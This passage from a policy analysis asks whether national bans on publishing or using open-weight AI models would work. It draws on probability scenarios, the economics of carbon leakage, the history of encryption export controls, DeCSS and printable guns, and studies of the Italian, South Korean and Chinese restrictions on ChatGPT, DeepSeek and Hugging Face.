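A government could try to give defenders a head start by letting selected organisations use the model before the public can. Those organisations would have to finish their protections before attackers found a substitute and before anyone published the weights. With Commey's assumed rate for attackers and a six-month delay, defenders who need three months on average would succeed about 74% of the time, compared with 18% for those who need two years on average.

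### Reactions, relocation and rare skills

So far, each country's chance of publication has been fixed and independent of the others. But a single event can change every developer's mind. If people used an open model in a deadly attack, the chances might fall to 0.1 in Arland, 0.2 in Borland and 0.02 in Corland. The chance that anyone published would then be 29%, far lower than under any single country's ban in the table. Similarly, in 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, which they did at a conference the following February. A shared event can also encourage publication, for instance if rivals see one company succeed with an open model and decide to release theirs.

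Correlated decisions make a model less likely to appear, even if each country's own chance of publishing one stays the same. They can also make a ban less useful. Suppose all the developers follow the same news and differ only in how bold they are, so that Arland's developers publish only when Borland's do. The chance of publication is then 0.8 instead of 0.91, but Arland's ban doesn't change it.

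Arland's ban might change what Borland's developers do. If they see an opportunity to win Arland's former users and their chance of publishing rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the overall chance returns to its pre-ban level of 0.91. If they rely on Arland's published models, the ban lowers their chance instead. NTIA cites a think tank's comment that leading Chinese labs had used the architecture and training process of Meta's open Llama models to train models that performed about as well. Without such help, Borland's chance might fall to 0.6, which would reduce the overall chance after the ban to 0.64. Any new model would also take longer to appear, so the delay could exceed the original *L*. If Arland also restricted chips that Borland depends on, this effect would be stronger.

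This advantage may not last. Borland's developers can keep using the models Arland has already released, and they now have more reason to learn to do without new ones. NTIA also quotes RAND, a research organisation, which advises anyone trying to control open models to consider which foreign actors could build equally capable ones.

Some of Arland's developers might leave. If moving abroad cost a company $60 million, and publishing earned it $20 million a year more than keeping its models closed, the move would pay for itself in three years, provided the new host country kept allowing publication. Moving would cost more for a company with government contracts and its own data centres in Arland than for a small lab that rents its computers. Individual researchers could also resign and join a company in Borland. If Arland's ban drove out one lab with a 0.25 chance of publishing elsewhere, the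 overall chance that at least one developer publishes would be 0.865, which would undo about half of the ban's effect.

Governments have dealt with the relocation of production before. Barrett describes how industrial countries phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals had to stop production from moving to countries outside the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls those chemicals. The treaty compensated developing countries for the cost of complying and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A release ban that applies only to a country's own developers includes neither measure.

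A ban is most powerful when very few developers can make the model. If nobody in Borland could make it, Arland's ban would cut the chance of publication from 0.55 to 0.10. Agreements are also easier in this situation. Barrett gives the example of the United States and Canada cleaning up the Great Lakes, where each can credibly threaten to pollute again if the other does. In a larger group, members who retaliate against one country also harm each other. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, note that the gap between countries developing the most advanced AI and those mostly using it can leave cooperation on safety to a few key decision-makers. But Arland's ban would lose much of its effect once Borland could make the model too.

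### Leakage

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. If one country makes it expensive to emit carbon dioxide, some production may move to countries with laxer rules. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, defines the leakage rate in its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) as the increase in emissions outside the countries taking action divided by the reduction inside them. If a policy cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home and causes 25 tonnes more abroad, the leakage rate is 25%.

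The same calculation works for published models. Suppose Arland's ban stops ten releases a year, and foreign developers respond by publishing six models they would otherwise have kept private. The leakage rate is 60%, and the world has four fewer open models. Models that Borland's developers would have published anyway don't count as leakage, even if they are as capable as the ones Arland stopped. A ban with no leakage can therefore still fail to keep an ability out of public hands.

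*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 modelling studies whose estimates of leakage ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. A negative rate means that emissions also fell elsewhere, for example because cleaner technology spread. The equivalent for AI models would be foreign labs publishing less after losing Arland's models. The IPCC mentions a study with rates as high as 130%, which would mean that the policy increased global emissions, but considers such results unlikely in practice.

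Studies of observed carbon leakage tend to find less than the highest forecasts. An OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, used data on manufacturing in 49 countries and found a median rate of about 3% and an average of 14%, with higher rates in small open economies. Chen and colleagues found evidence that some firms had moved investment out of regions with emissions trading. They also cite an estimate that leakage from industrial competition would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts, another case where the outcome depends heavily on which country takes part.

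Open models could easily have much higher leakage. The IPCC cites research suggesting that transport costs, local market conditions and differences between products favour local production. A foreign steelmaker also needs energy and raw materials for every extra tonne, whereas a foreign developer can supply another million copies of a model at almost no cost. Suppose the ban prevents 10 million downloads of Arland's ten models, and people download existing foreign models 9 million more times instead. Measured by downloads, leakage is 90%, even if foreign developers have published nothing new.

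The harm also adds up differently. Cutting emissions by half prevents roughly half of the warming they would have caused, but halving the number of dangerous models may achieve little if an attacker needs only one. Carbon leakage is a better comparison for business use. Running a model for customers takes chips and electricity for every request, and switching suppliers takes staff time and new contracts, so foreign companies could not replace Arland's services as easily as they could replace its files.

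## Earlier attempts to contain copyable technology: encryption, DVD software and gun files

Arland's ban is hypothetical, but governments and companies have tried to contain copyable files before. The United States restricted exports of encryption software until 2000. Film studios went to court to suppress a program that unlocked DVDs, and the State Department told a Texas company to take down plans for a printable gun. The files stayed available in all three cases, but the encryption controls still left many people with weaker software for years, including Americans, even though the export rules did not apply to them.

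### Encryption on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra bit in its length doubles the work of finding it by trial and error. A 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work as a 40-bit key.

After the Second World War, the customers for encryption were almost all military, and US export law treated it as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) explains that exporters needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, whether or not that customer could buy the same thing elsewhere. When academics began publishing on cryptography in the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on research. It got only a voluntary arrangement in which authors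 could send it their papers for comment, though the government had much more success controlling products.

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a study that Congress had requested, concluded from talks with senior officials that one main purpose of export controls on encryption was to delay its spread, which officials did not expect to prevent forever. Another was to learn what companies were developing and to influence it, since anyone who wanted to export encryption had to ask permission.

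In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with the software industry to quickly approve products with 40-bit keys. The Council could find no analytical basis for that number and thought it was probably a political compromise. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. By January 1996, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology needed eight days on a single $83,000 machine. Even so, Diffie and Landau think that widespread 40-bit encryption would have hampered the NSA, because it had only a fraction of a second to decide whether a message was worth recording.

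### One programmer and a prosecutor

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), with keys far longer than US export rules allowed. Someone posted it to Usenet, an international network of discussion groups, in June 1991. Exporting the program without a licence was a felony. Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993, according to *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program* (Weise, 1996).

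Zimmermann maintained that someone else had put PGP on the internet. Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996 without giving a reason, and cautioned against reading the decision as a change of policy (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996). By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan, and the government had not objected. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it, so new releases could also leave the United States on paper.

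If the controls were meant to stop determined people from getting strong encryption, they clearly failed with PGP. But anyone who wanted PGP had to find the program, install it and persuade their correspondents to do the same, and most people used whatever came with their software.

### Weak by default

American companies could sell strong encryption at home, so Netscape and Microsoft offered separate domestic and export versions of their browsers. The export versions encrypted web pages with 40-bit keys and set up connections with 512-bit keys in RSA, a system that needs much longer keys for the same strength. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who sued the government over export controls, writes on the cr.yp.to blog (2024) that 95% of encrypted web connections in the late 1990s had this 512-bit limit.

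Other companies sold the weaker product to everyone. Diffie and Landau note that the typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second version cost money, and that version had to work with the first. Having two versions also made it clear to foreign customers that theirs was inferior. This is Bradford's non-divisibility, but here an export rule changed what companies sold at home.

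Some companies and universities removed more encryption from their software than the law required. Kerberos, a program that checks users' identities, could also encrypt their data. Most sites that distributed it stripped out all the encryption code to avoid trouble, which made it less useful even for checking identities. The National Research Council also heard from a company that had dropped every cryptographic feature from a product because of how it expected the licensing process to go.

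The Council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption worldwide. American products accounted for more than half of global information technology sales, and very few foreign companies offered general-purpose software with encryption built in. The U.S. Department of Commerce likewise argued that controls could be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography.

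It is uncertain how much of the delay the controls caused. Encryption was also rare inside the United States, where no law restricted its use, and the Council thought a lack of interest in security was probably part of the reason. Patents may have contributed too, since the American patent on RSA lasted until 2000.

Surveys of web servers give a better idea of the size of the effect. In January 2000, the month the United States relaxed its rules, more than 40% of secure sites outside the country offered only weak encryption, according to Netcraft's *Most sites ready for SSL progress*. The problem had not disappeared two years later. Netcraft's *Crypto regulations cast long shadow* reports a survey, which Leyden (2002) dates to March 2002, of the sites still using short keys:

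| Country | Secure sites with short keys |
|---|---|
| Canada | 13.5% |
| United States | 15.1% |
| United Kingdom | 26.5% |
| Spain | 31.9% |
| France | 41.1% |

France had restricted encryption under its own laws, so its figure is little evidence of what the American laws did. Britain is a better comparison, and its share of sites using short keys was 11 percentage points higher than the American share. American sites had always been free to use strong encryption, yet 15.1% still used short keys, which suggests that neglect accounted for some of the weak encryption everywhere. Netcraft points out that browsers showed the same padlock symbol whatever the key length, so customers had no reason to complain. In the later survey, only about 0.2% of sites were limited to weak encryption.

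The encryption controls did not noticeably hold back online business. Bernstein notes that Amazon's annual revenue grew from about $16 million in 1996 to $1.64 billion in 1999, while the controls were still in force. Companies did business online with weaker security, and Bernstein recalls that other flaws in their software were often easier to attack.

Traces of the export rules remained much longer. When a browser contacts a server, the two first agree on a form of encryption. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which someone between the two could trick the server into using an old export-grade key and then break it. Bugs in several major browsers made them accept the weak key. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7% of servers with certificates that browsers trusted still allowed such keys. The share soon fell to 6.5%,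 but a week after the announcement the websites of the US Senate and the Securities and Exchange Commission still allowed export-grade keys.

A related attack, Logjam, exploited another setting that programmers had added to comply with the 1990s rules. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular domains were vulnerable to it. Most of these sites relied on the same 512-bit number. After a week of computation on that number, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute.

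### Why Washington gave up

The government tried several compromises before it abandoned the limits on key length. From 1997 it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. In September 1998 it relaxed the rules on 56-bit products generally. Diffie and Landau write that by then customers around the world wanted 128 bits, since a stronger system seemed to cost no more than a weak one.

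The US government also sought help from other exporters. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and on technology with military uses. In December 1998 its 33 members agreed to lift controls on mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control anything stronger. But the agreement had no direct legal force. Koops's *Crypto Law Survey* explains that each member had to write it into national law. Policies at the time ranged from no controls in Denmark to fairly strict ones in France.

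Reports about Echelon, an American-led surveillance network, then made many Europeans suspect that the United States was spying on their companies. European governments became more interested in protecting their communications than in helping the United States read them. In the United States, a bill to loosen the controls was heading for a vote in the House of Representatives when the Clinton administration announced in September 1999 that it would change the rules itself.

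The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could export widely sold products of any key length after a single government review, and people who published open-source encryption code only had to notify the government. Many sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. The European Union announced in June that it would end controls on exports among its members and to close partners, and the United States largely followed in July.

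Diffie and Landau attribute the retreat partly to the internet, which increased demand for encryption, and partly to open-source software. The old policy assumed that an identifiable company made each product and was responsible for it. A loose group of volunteers in several countries was much harder to regulate, and foreign programmers could easily add encryption to an American operating system if they had its source code. The US military also wanted to buy commercial software, which would not be secure enough if the export rules discouraged companies from including strong encryption.

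They conclude that the policy "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years. For much of that time, a few companies made encryption equipment, mainly for governments. The controls became much harder to maintain once a single programmer could write a good encryption program and anyone could copy it.

### What the product surveys counted

Critics of the controls often argued that foreigners could already buy strong encryption elsewhere. Henry Wolfe, a computer security lecturer in New Zealand, called the controls "futile" for this reason (Wolfe, in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*). Two surveys, 17 years apart, tried to count the alternatives.

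Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. They started with a database that a security company had kept since 1993, which listed 656 foreign products in December 1997. To update it, they asked for information on mailing lists, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. They counted any hardware or software that included cryptography, from computer chips to email programs.

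At least 167 of the products, about a fifth, used methods stronger than the 56-bit American standard. The survey also identified 512 foreign companies, but that count includes distributors. Some of the growth since 1997 came from better searching. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six because the researchers found five products from a company founded in 1996.

Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American encryption products to be of similar quality on average, drawing on many that one of their laboratories had bought or downloaded. Network Associates, which sold encryption software, owned that laboratory, and Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, partly funded the project. These interests are a reason for some caution about the judgement of quality, though they don't make the count wrong.

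The later survey, *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016), was about a different policy. Officials in the United States and Britain were considering laws that would require back doors in encryption products, and the researchers wanted to know whether criminals could simply switch to foreign ones. They found 865 products from 55 countries. Of the 546 from outside the United States, 44% were free and 34% were open source. Readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter helped compile an initial list of about 600 products, and the researchers found the rest through Wikipedia, app stores and other websites.

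"A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products" describes its total as a lower bound, so the fall from 805 foreign products in the earlier survey to 546 does not show that the supply had shrunk. Its assessment of quality is weaker than the earlier survey's. It found no reason to think foreign products were worse, but relied on marketing material and the general strength of cryptography research abroad.

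Both surveys give good evidence that someone outside the United States could find an alternative, but much less evidence about what people used. A messaging app with millions of users and a program with a dozen each count as one product. The number of countries can also mislead. Algeria's only entry in the 2016 survey, for example, is a cipher for hobbyists' circuit boards.

The 1999 survey does not support the conclusion Schneier and colleagues draw from it, that export controls had done nothing to reduce availability worldwide. Hoffman's team counted products after decades of controls and had no way to know how many there would have been without them. The controls may even have encouraged some foreign products, which would be a form of leakage. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and a US government advisory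 committee credited it with half of Europe's internet banking market. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program that added 128-bit encryption to connections from export browsers.

The 2016 survey also shows that work on a program can continue after its original developers stop. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014. Within two years, developers in France, Germany and Tanzania were maintaining their own versions. Silent Circle, an American company that sold encrypted communications, also moved its headquarters to Switzerland in 2014.

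### The DVD program

Film studios encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could read them. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, released DeCSS, a small program that removed the encryption. He had written it with two people he knew online. The studios sued several Americans for posting the program, under a 1998 US law against tools for bypassing copy protection. In August 2000 a federal court in New York permanently barred the hacker magazine *2600* from posting the program or linking to copies elsewhere. An appeals court upheld the order in November 2001.

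Norwegian courts cleared the program's author, Johansen, even though distributing it was illegal elsewhere. Prosecutors charged him in 2002, but an Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, finding that he was entitled to access films he had bought. A higher court upheld the acquittal that December.

The American injunction did not remove the program from the internet. Programmers rewrote it in other computer languages, printed it on T-shirts and turned it into a long series of haiku. David Touretzky, a computer scientist in Pittsburgh, collected many of these versions on a university website. In a separate case, a California appeals court ruled in 2004 that the DVD industry could not treat the information as a trade secret because it had already spread widely. The French project behind the free media player VLC wrote its own code for playing encrypted DVDs and continued to distribute it.

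Companies that tried to sell such programs in the United States had less success. In February 2004 a court ordered 321 Studios, whose software copied DVDs, to stop selling any version that could bypass the encryption, and the company closed that summer. RealNetworks, a much larger company, launched RealDVD in 2008, but a court soon stopped its sale. The law prevented most business use in the United States but did little to limit access, because individuals could still download free programs that did the same thing.

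### The printable gun

In early May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, published the files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of printed plastic. Within days, the State Department told the group to take the files down while it decided whether posting them amounted to exporting weapons data without a licence, under the same munitions rules that had once covered encryption. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and copies were circulating on file-sharing sites.

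The group sued in 2015, arguing that the order violated its right to free speech. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication from 1 August. Several states objected, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the plan the day before it was due to begin. Wilson then offered to send the files directly to American customers. The Trump administration transferred control of such files to the Commerce Department in 2020, and an appeals court allowed the transfer the following year. Under the new rules, anyone who wants to post printer-ready files online still needs a licence.

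Anyone who had the files still needed a printer, and the printed gun could fail. Wilson's group had used a second-hand printer that cost about $8,000, and one of the Liberators that police in New South Wales printed and tested blew apart. Most people who downloaded the files in the first few days probably never printed a gun.

The designs improved without Defense Distributed. In 2020 a pseudonymous group published the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that combines printed parts with metal parts sold in ordinary shops. Its main designer lived in Germany and intended it for people in countries with strict gun laws. Rebels in Myanmar later made and used it. American litigation over the Liberator had little effect on this new design from abroad.

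### Why failures are easier to see

In 2015 advocates recalled the fight over encryption as having a clear outcome. New America's *With Encryption Once Again under threat* says policymakers had accepted the benefits of strong encryption by the end of the 1990s. That is a fair account of how the dispute ended, but it leaves out the years when the controls partly worked.

Failed controls leave court cases, angry programmers and files that anyone can still download, while a successful delay leaves much less evidence. Few people outside a company would know that it had dropped encryption from a product, and the NSA could not publish a list of the messages it had read because that encryption was missing. A programmer who decided not to post something because of the law would not appear in either product survey.

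The three cases here are also famous because someone published a file and the authorities reacted. They cannot show how often such controls fail, because they leave out the cases in which nobody published anything. But it is hard to check whether the unseen successes people can easily imagine took place, and intelligence agencies had their own reasons to defend the policy. The server surveys are more useful than either side's general claims because they measured what people were using.

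### How open weights compare

| | Encryption software | DeCSS | Printable guns | Large open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of making it | One programmer's time, in the case of PGP | A few people's spare time | A small group's time and a printer | Millions of dollars in computing, plus specialist staff |
| Capable makers | Hundreds of companies and many individuals | Many programmers | Many hobbyists | Probably a few dozen organisations |
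| File size | Small enough for a floppy disk | Tens of kilobytes | A few megabytes | Hundreds of gigabytes for the largest |
| Equipment needed | An ordinary computer | A computer with a DVD drive | A printer, some metal parts and ammunition | A server with powerful chips for the largest |
| Need for new versions | Low, since good methods last for decades | Low, since the DVD format stayed the same | Moderate, since early designs were crude | High for users who want to stay near the best |

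These cases strongly support the claim that weights will remain available once someone publishes them. The prosecutors, the studios and the State Department all failed to recall the files, although Defense Distributed obeyed the order at once. Downloading a large model can be inconvenient, but one patient person can still make a copy for others. A full floppy disk took about 80 minutes to send over a 2,400-bit-per-second modem, a common speed around the time of PGP's release. Over a 100-megabit connection, the compressed Mistral-7B takes about six minutes and a 500-gigabyte version of Kimi K2.5 takes about 11 hours.

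A much bigger difference is that AI models cost far more to make. Volunteers could rebuild PGP from a book, and three developers in three countries could each take over TrueCrypt. Volunteers can modify an existing model cheaply, but few could train a better one from scratch. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put the computing cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Organisations that can spend this much usually have offices, bank accounts and suppliers, so their governments can find them far more easily than they could find the designer of the FGC-9.

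Copyable technologies differ in how much they depend on new versions. A well-designed encryption method from the 1990s can still protect a message, and DeCSS kept working because the industry could not change the DVD format without making existing players useless. Studios learned from this and made the later Blu-ray format so that they could change the keys on new discs after a leak, which means copying programs need regular updates. Businesses that use open models likewise depend on new releases, but someone seeking dangerous knowledge may need only one old model that can supply it.

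Governments also have an opportunity to control the largest AI models through equipment, which they lacked with encryption. These models need chips that governments already track and restrict, whereas nobody could have controlled PGP by restricting personal computers. Chip restrictions matter less for small models, which run on ordinary computers. Restricting equipment also became less useful against printed guns, because cheap printers became good enough to make them within a few years.

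The encryption controls probably worked as well as they did because American companies dominated the market. An American release rule would not have this advantage in 2026, when most of the capable open-weight models come from China. A Chinese release rule would be closer to the American policy of the 1990s, because it would restrict the main supplier. Even in the 1990s, however, foreign companies such as Brokat found customers whom American companies could not serve.

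None of these cases directly tests a rule against use. The United States allowed anyone to import foreign encryption and use it at home, so a bank in New York could legally have bought any of the 805 products. The American law against DeCSS is a better precedent, because it applied inside the country to a program from abroad. It kept companies such as RealNetworks out of the market, and a ban on using certain models might likewise stop firms that now run them openly.

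The effect on ordinary users is harder to predict. Most people in the 1990s accepted weak encryption because it came with their browser and they couldn't tell the difference. Many people now use whichever AI model is built into their software, so a rule that changed the software company's choice of model would also change what they use. But the company would notice if the permitted model was worse or cost ten times as much to run. It would then have a stronger reason than a 1990s web shop did to lobby against the rule, move the work abroad or quietly keep using the forbidden model.

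## What happened when governments blocked AI services

AI services have left better evidence of their use than strong encryption did in the 1990s, because programmers and scientists publish dated work that researchers can compare before and after a block. Most of the well-documented cases since 2023 involve a company's service rather than model weights. The main exception is China's blocking of Hugging Face, a site that distributes weights.

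### Four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The regulator saw no legal basis for the mass collection of data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI responded by refusing connections from Italy. It restored the service on 28 April after addressing the regulator's concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied how Italy's ChatGPT ban affected activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They followed more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France, and compared the change in Italians' activity with the change in the other two countries to rule out anything that affected all three equally. On the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely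 to publish a release, meaning a finished version of a program. The difference disappeared later that week.

The 50% drop was from a low base, since only about 2.4% of users with a listed organisation published a release on a given day. The ban lowered the Italian rate by 1.2 percentage points. The sample included roughly 960 such Italians, so about a dozen fewer published a release each day. Broader measures of their coding activity did not change significantly, and neither did releases by users without an organisation.

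The economists later replaced this paper with a larger study that did not find the same result. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days on each side of the ban. On an average day, about 23% of users did some productive work on GitHub, and the ban made no detectable difference to that share. However, Italians closed fewer issues (bug reports or feature requests). People with newer accounts seem to have done slightly more work without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing these users down. In research they cite, 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect.

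*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found that the same ban reduced Italians' productivity by 6.4%. The study followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months. Bonabi and colleagues argue that Kreitmeir and Raschky's period was too short to capture the effect. But they found a fall of 8.7% in the first week alone, so the length of the period cannot fully explain why the results differ. The teams also used different comparison countries and different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a user did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi's team counted how much each user did. Average output probably changed by less than 10%, and it isn't certain that it fell.

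Both teams found signs that Italians looked for ways around the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 index points on the first working day and were 21 points higher on average that week. The index measures relative search interest, not the share of Italians who searched. About 9% more Italians connected to Tor, an anonymity network, through unlisted entry points, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. These figures cover everyone online in Italy, and nobody knows how many of the people searching were programmers or ever reached ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their networks.

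If some programmers kept using ChatGPT despite the ban, the average effect understates the effect on those who lost access. For example, if half the programmers got around the ban and worked as before, a 6.4% average fall would mean a 12.8% fall among the rest.

Programmers in Italy could also still use GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Steady output could mean that programmers evaded the ban, that they switched to another product, or that they did not yet depend on a four-month-old chatbot. Only evasion would mean the ban had failed. Companies that have since built models into their products have much more to replace, as DoorDash's six-month estimate suggests.

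### Scientific papers from countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran. To open an account, people needed a phone number and an internet address in a permitted country. China also restricted it, telling its large technology companies not to offer the service. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) examined whether scientists in such countries used ChatGPT anyway.

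They had no access to account records, so they looked for ChatGPT's style in abstracts, the summaries at the start of scientific papers. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" were much more common in the polished versions. They then ran the program on preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them. These included about 234,000 from two biomedical archives and 106,000 from arXiv, which covers fields such as physics, mathematics and computer science.

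The program wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of papers from before ChatGPT's release. On arXiv, it made more of these errors with papers from countries that had access, which would tend to hide any extra use in the restricted countries.

The table gives the estimated difference in ChatGPT use, in percentage points, after adjusting for each paper's subject and date. A positive number means use was higher where ChatGPT was unavailable.

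| Archive | First ten weeks after release | Whole period, to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | 0.0 | +7.9 |
| arXiv | −2.1 | +2.2 |

Neither difference in the first ten weeks was statistically significant. By August 2023, the program flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with access.

Many scientists in restricted countries clearly used ChatGPT, but it is much harder to know how many would have used it without the restrictions. Chinese researchers often need to publish in English, so they may have had more use for it than scientists elsewhere. To check this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. They again found no significant difference at first and slightly more use in the restricted countries later. But more than 80% of the restricted group's papers came from China, so this is largely a comparison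 between China and its neighbours, which differ in much more than their access to ChatGPT. Without the restrictions, the Chinese figure might have been 30% instead of 22%.

Some of the later papers may also reflect the use of other models. Baidu's Ernie Bot became available to the Chinese public at the end of August 2023, after the gap had already appeared. Chinese scientists could then legally use a domestic model for the last seven months of the study, and its English may have resembled ChatGPT's. Editing companies abroad could also have polished some papers.

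Bao and colleagues conclude that the restrictions were ineffective in science, but their evidence shows only that much use continued despite them. A scientist who used ChatGPT once a year would look the same in this data as one who used it every day, because polishing an abstract takes only one session. Bao and colleagues also acknowledge that scientists may be better than most people at finding workarounds. The study's data end before July 2024, when OpenAI tightened its blocking of traffic from unsupported countries.

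### Four governments and DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model as both a free chatbot app and downloadable weights. Millions of people installed the app within days. The company stored their data on servers in China (AFP, *China’s DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea’s app stores*, 2025), and several governments objected.

| Country | What the government restricted | What the public could still use | Latest position |
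|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | The company's processing of Italians' data, from 30 January 2025 | The website and apps already installed | Service available, but the order's status is unclear |
| South Korea | New app downloads, from 15 February 2025 | The website and apps already installed | App back in stores since 28 April 2025 |
| Taiwan | Use by public bodies, from early 2025 | The app and website | Apparently still in force |
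| Australia | Use on federal government systems and devices, from 4 February 2025 | The app and website | Apparently still in force |

None of these governments stopped the public from downloading R1's weights. The Italian order concerned only what DeepSeek did with people's data, and someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends DeepSeek nothing. People who wanted a hosted version did not have to use DeepSeek's, because Microsoft had added R1 to its cloud service the day before the order.

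Italy used the same kind of measure against DeepSeek as it had against ChatGPT, but the result was very different. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, according to Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The authority then declared the company's data processing unlawful and warned of criminal and administrative penalties (the full order is in Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025)). DeepSeek had already withdrawn its app from Italian stores on 29 January, as PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* reports, but it left the website running.

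The Garante had no power to make internet providers block the site. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the Garante wrote to an association of smaller providers, which offered to discuss the matter but blocked nothing. Italian law already required providers to block illegal betting sites and pirated football broadcasts, but it had no similar rule for breaches of privacy law. Longo also thought American companies complied more readily because they had European offices and a large business to protect. OpenAI had cut off the whole country within days, whereas DeepSeek had much less to lose in Europe.

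DeepSeek later cooperated with another Italian regulator, the consumer authority, which opened a case in April 2025 about the chatbot's false answers. Reuters reported a year later that the authority had closed the case after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings on its website and app. ECC-Net Italia's *Artificial intelligence antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek* describes the service as reinstated after the company changed its data protection. It is unclear whether the Garante has formally withdrawn its order.

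South Korea's privacy regulator got more from DeepSeek with a narrower measure. The company's apps disappeared from Apple's and Google's Korean app stores in February (Associated Press, *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns*, 2025), but its website still worked (Nover, *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*). The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data and prompts elsewhere without permission (Reuters, *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*, 2025). DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, published a Korean version and accepted some of the regulator's recommendations (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*). Downloads resumed after ten weeks. If the aim was to change how DeepSeek handled data, the pause partly worked, even though Koreans could use the chatbot throughout.

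Taiwan and Australia restricted their own employees' use of DeepSeek. Taiwan's rule applied to government agencies, public schools and state-owned companies, and officials mainly feared that data would be sent to China. That concern applies much less to a copy of the weights on a computer with no outside connection. Australia ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems, which is probably broad enough to include the weights. An employer can inspect its own computers and discipline its staff, so these rules should be easier to enforce than a ban on use by the public. They are also the closest of the four to a limit on business use, although private companies remained free to use DeepSeek.

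Use of a new chatbot often falls once initial curiosity fades, even without a ban. Any drop in Italian or Korean visits to DeepSeek after January 2025 would therefore have to be compared with the change in similar countries that did not restrict it, as in the studies of the ChatGPT ban.

### China and Hugging Face

People in China began reporting trouble with Hugging Face in the spring of 2023, and that autumn the company confirmed that users there could not reach the site. The Chinese government did not publicly explain the block. Unlike the Italian orders, the block affected a library of downloadable models and data from thousands of organisations.

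Chinese developers could still get models from other sources. Alibaba had launched ModelScope, a similar library on Chinese servers, in November 2022. Other domestic hosts followed, including WiseModel and Gitee AI, and volunteers ran mirrors that copied files from Hugging Face. Foreign models also remained available through Chinese companies. In July 2023, for instance, Alibaba's cloud business announced support for Meta's Llama 2.

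The block evidently did not keep well-known foreign weights out of China. It may still have cost developers time, or kept them from obscure models that nobody had copied, but there seems to be no public measure of either effect. ModelScope's growth would be a poor measure because Chinese companies released many more open models in the following years, which would have brought the site more users even if Hugging Face had stayed accessible there.

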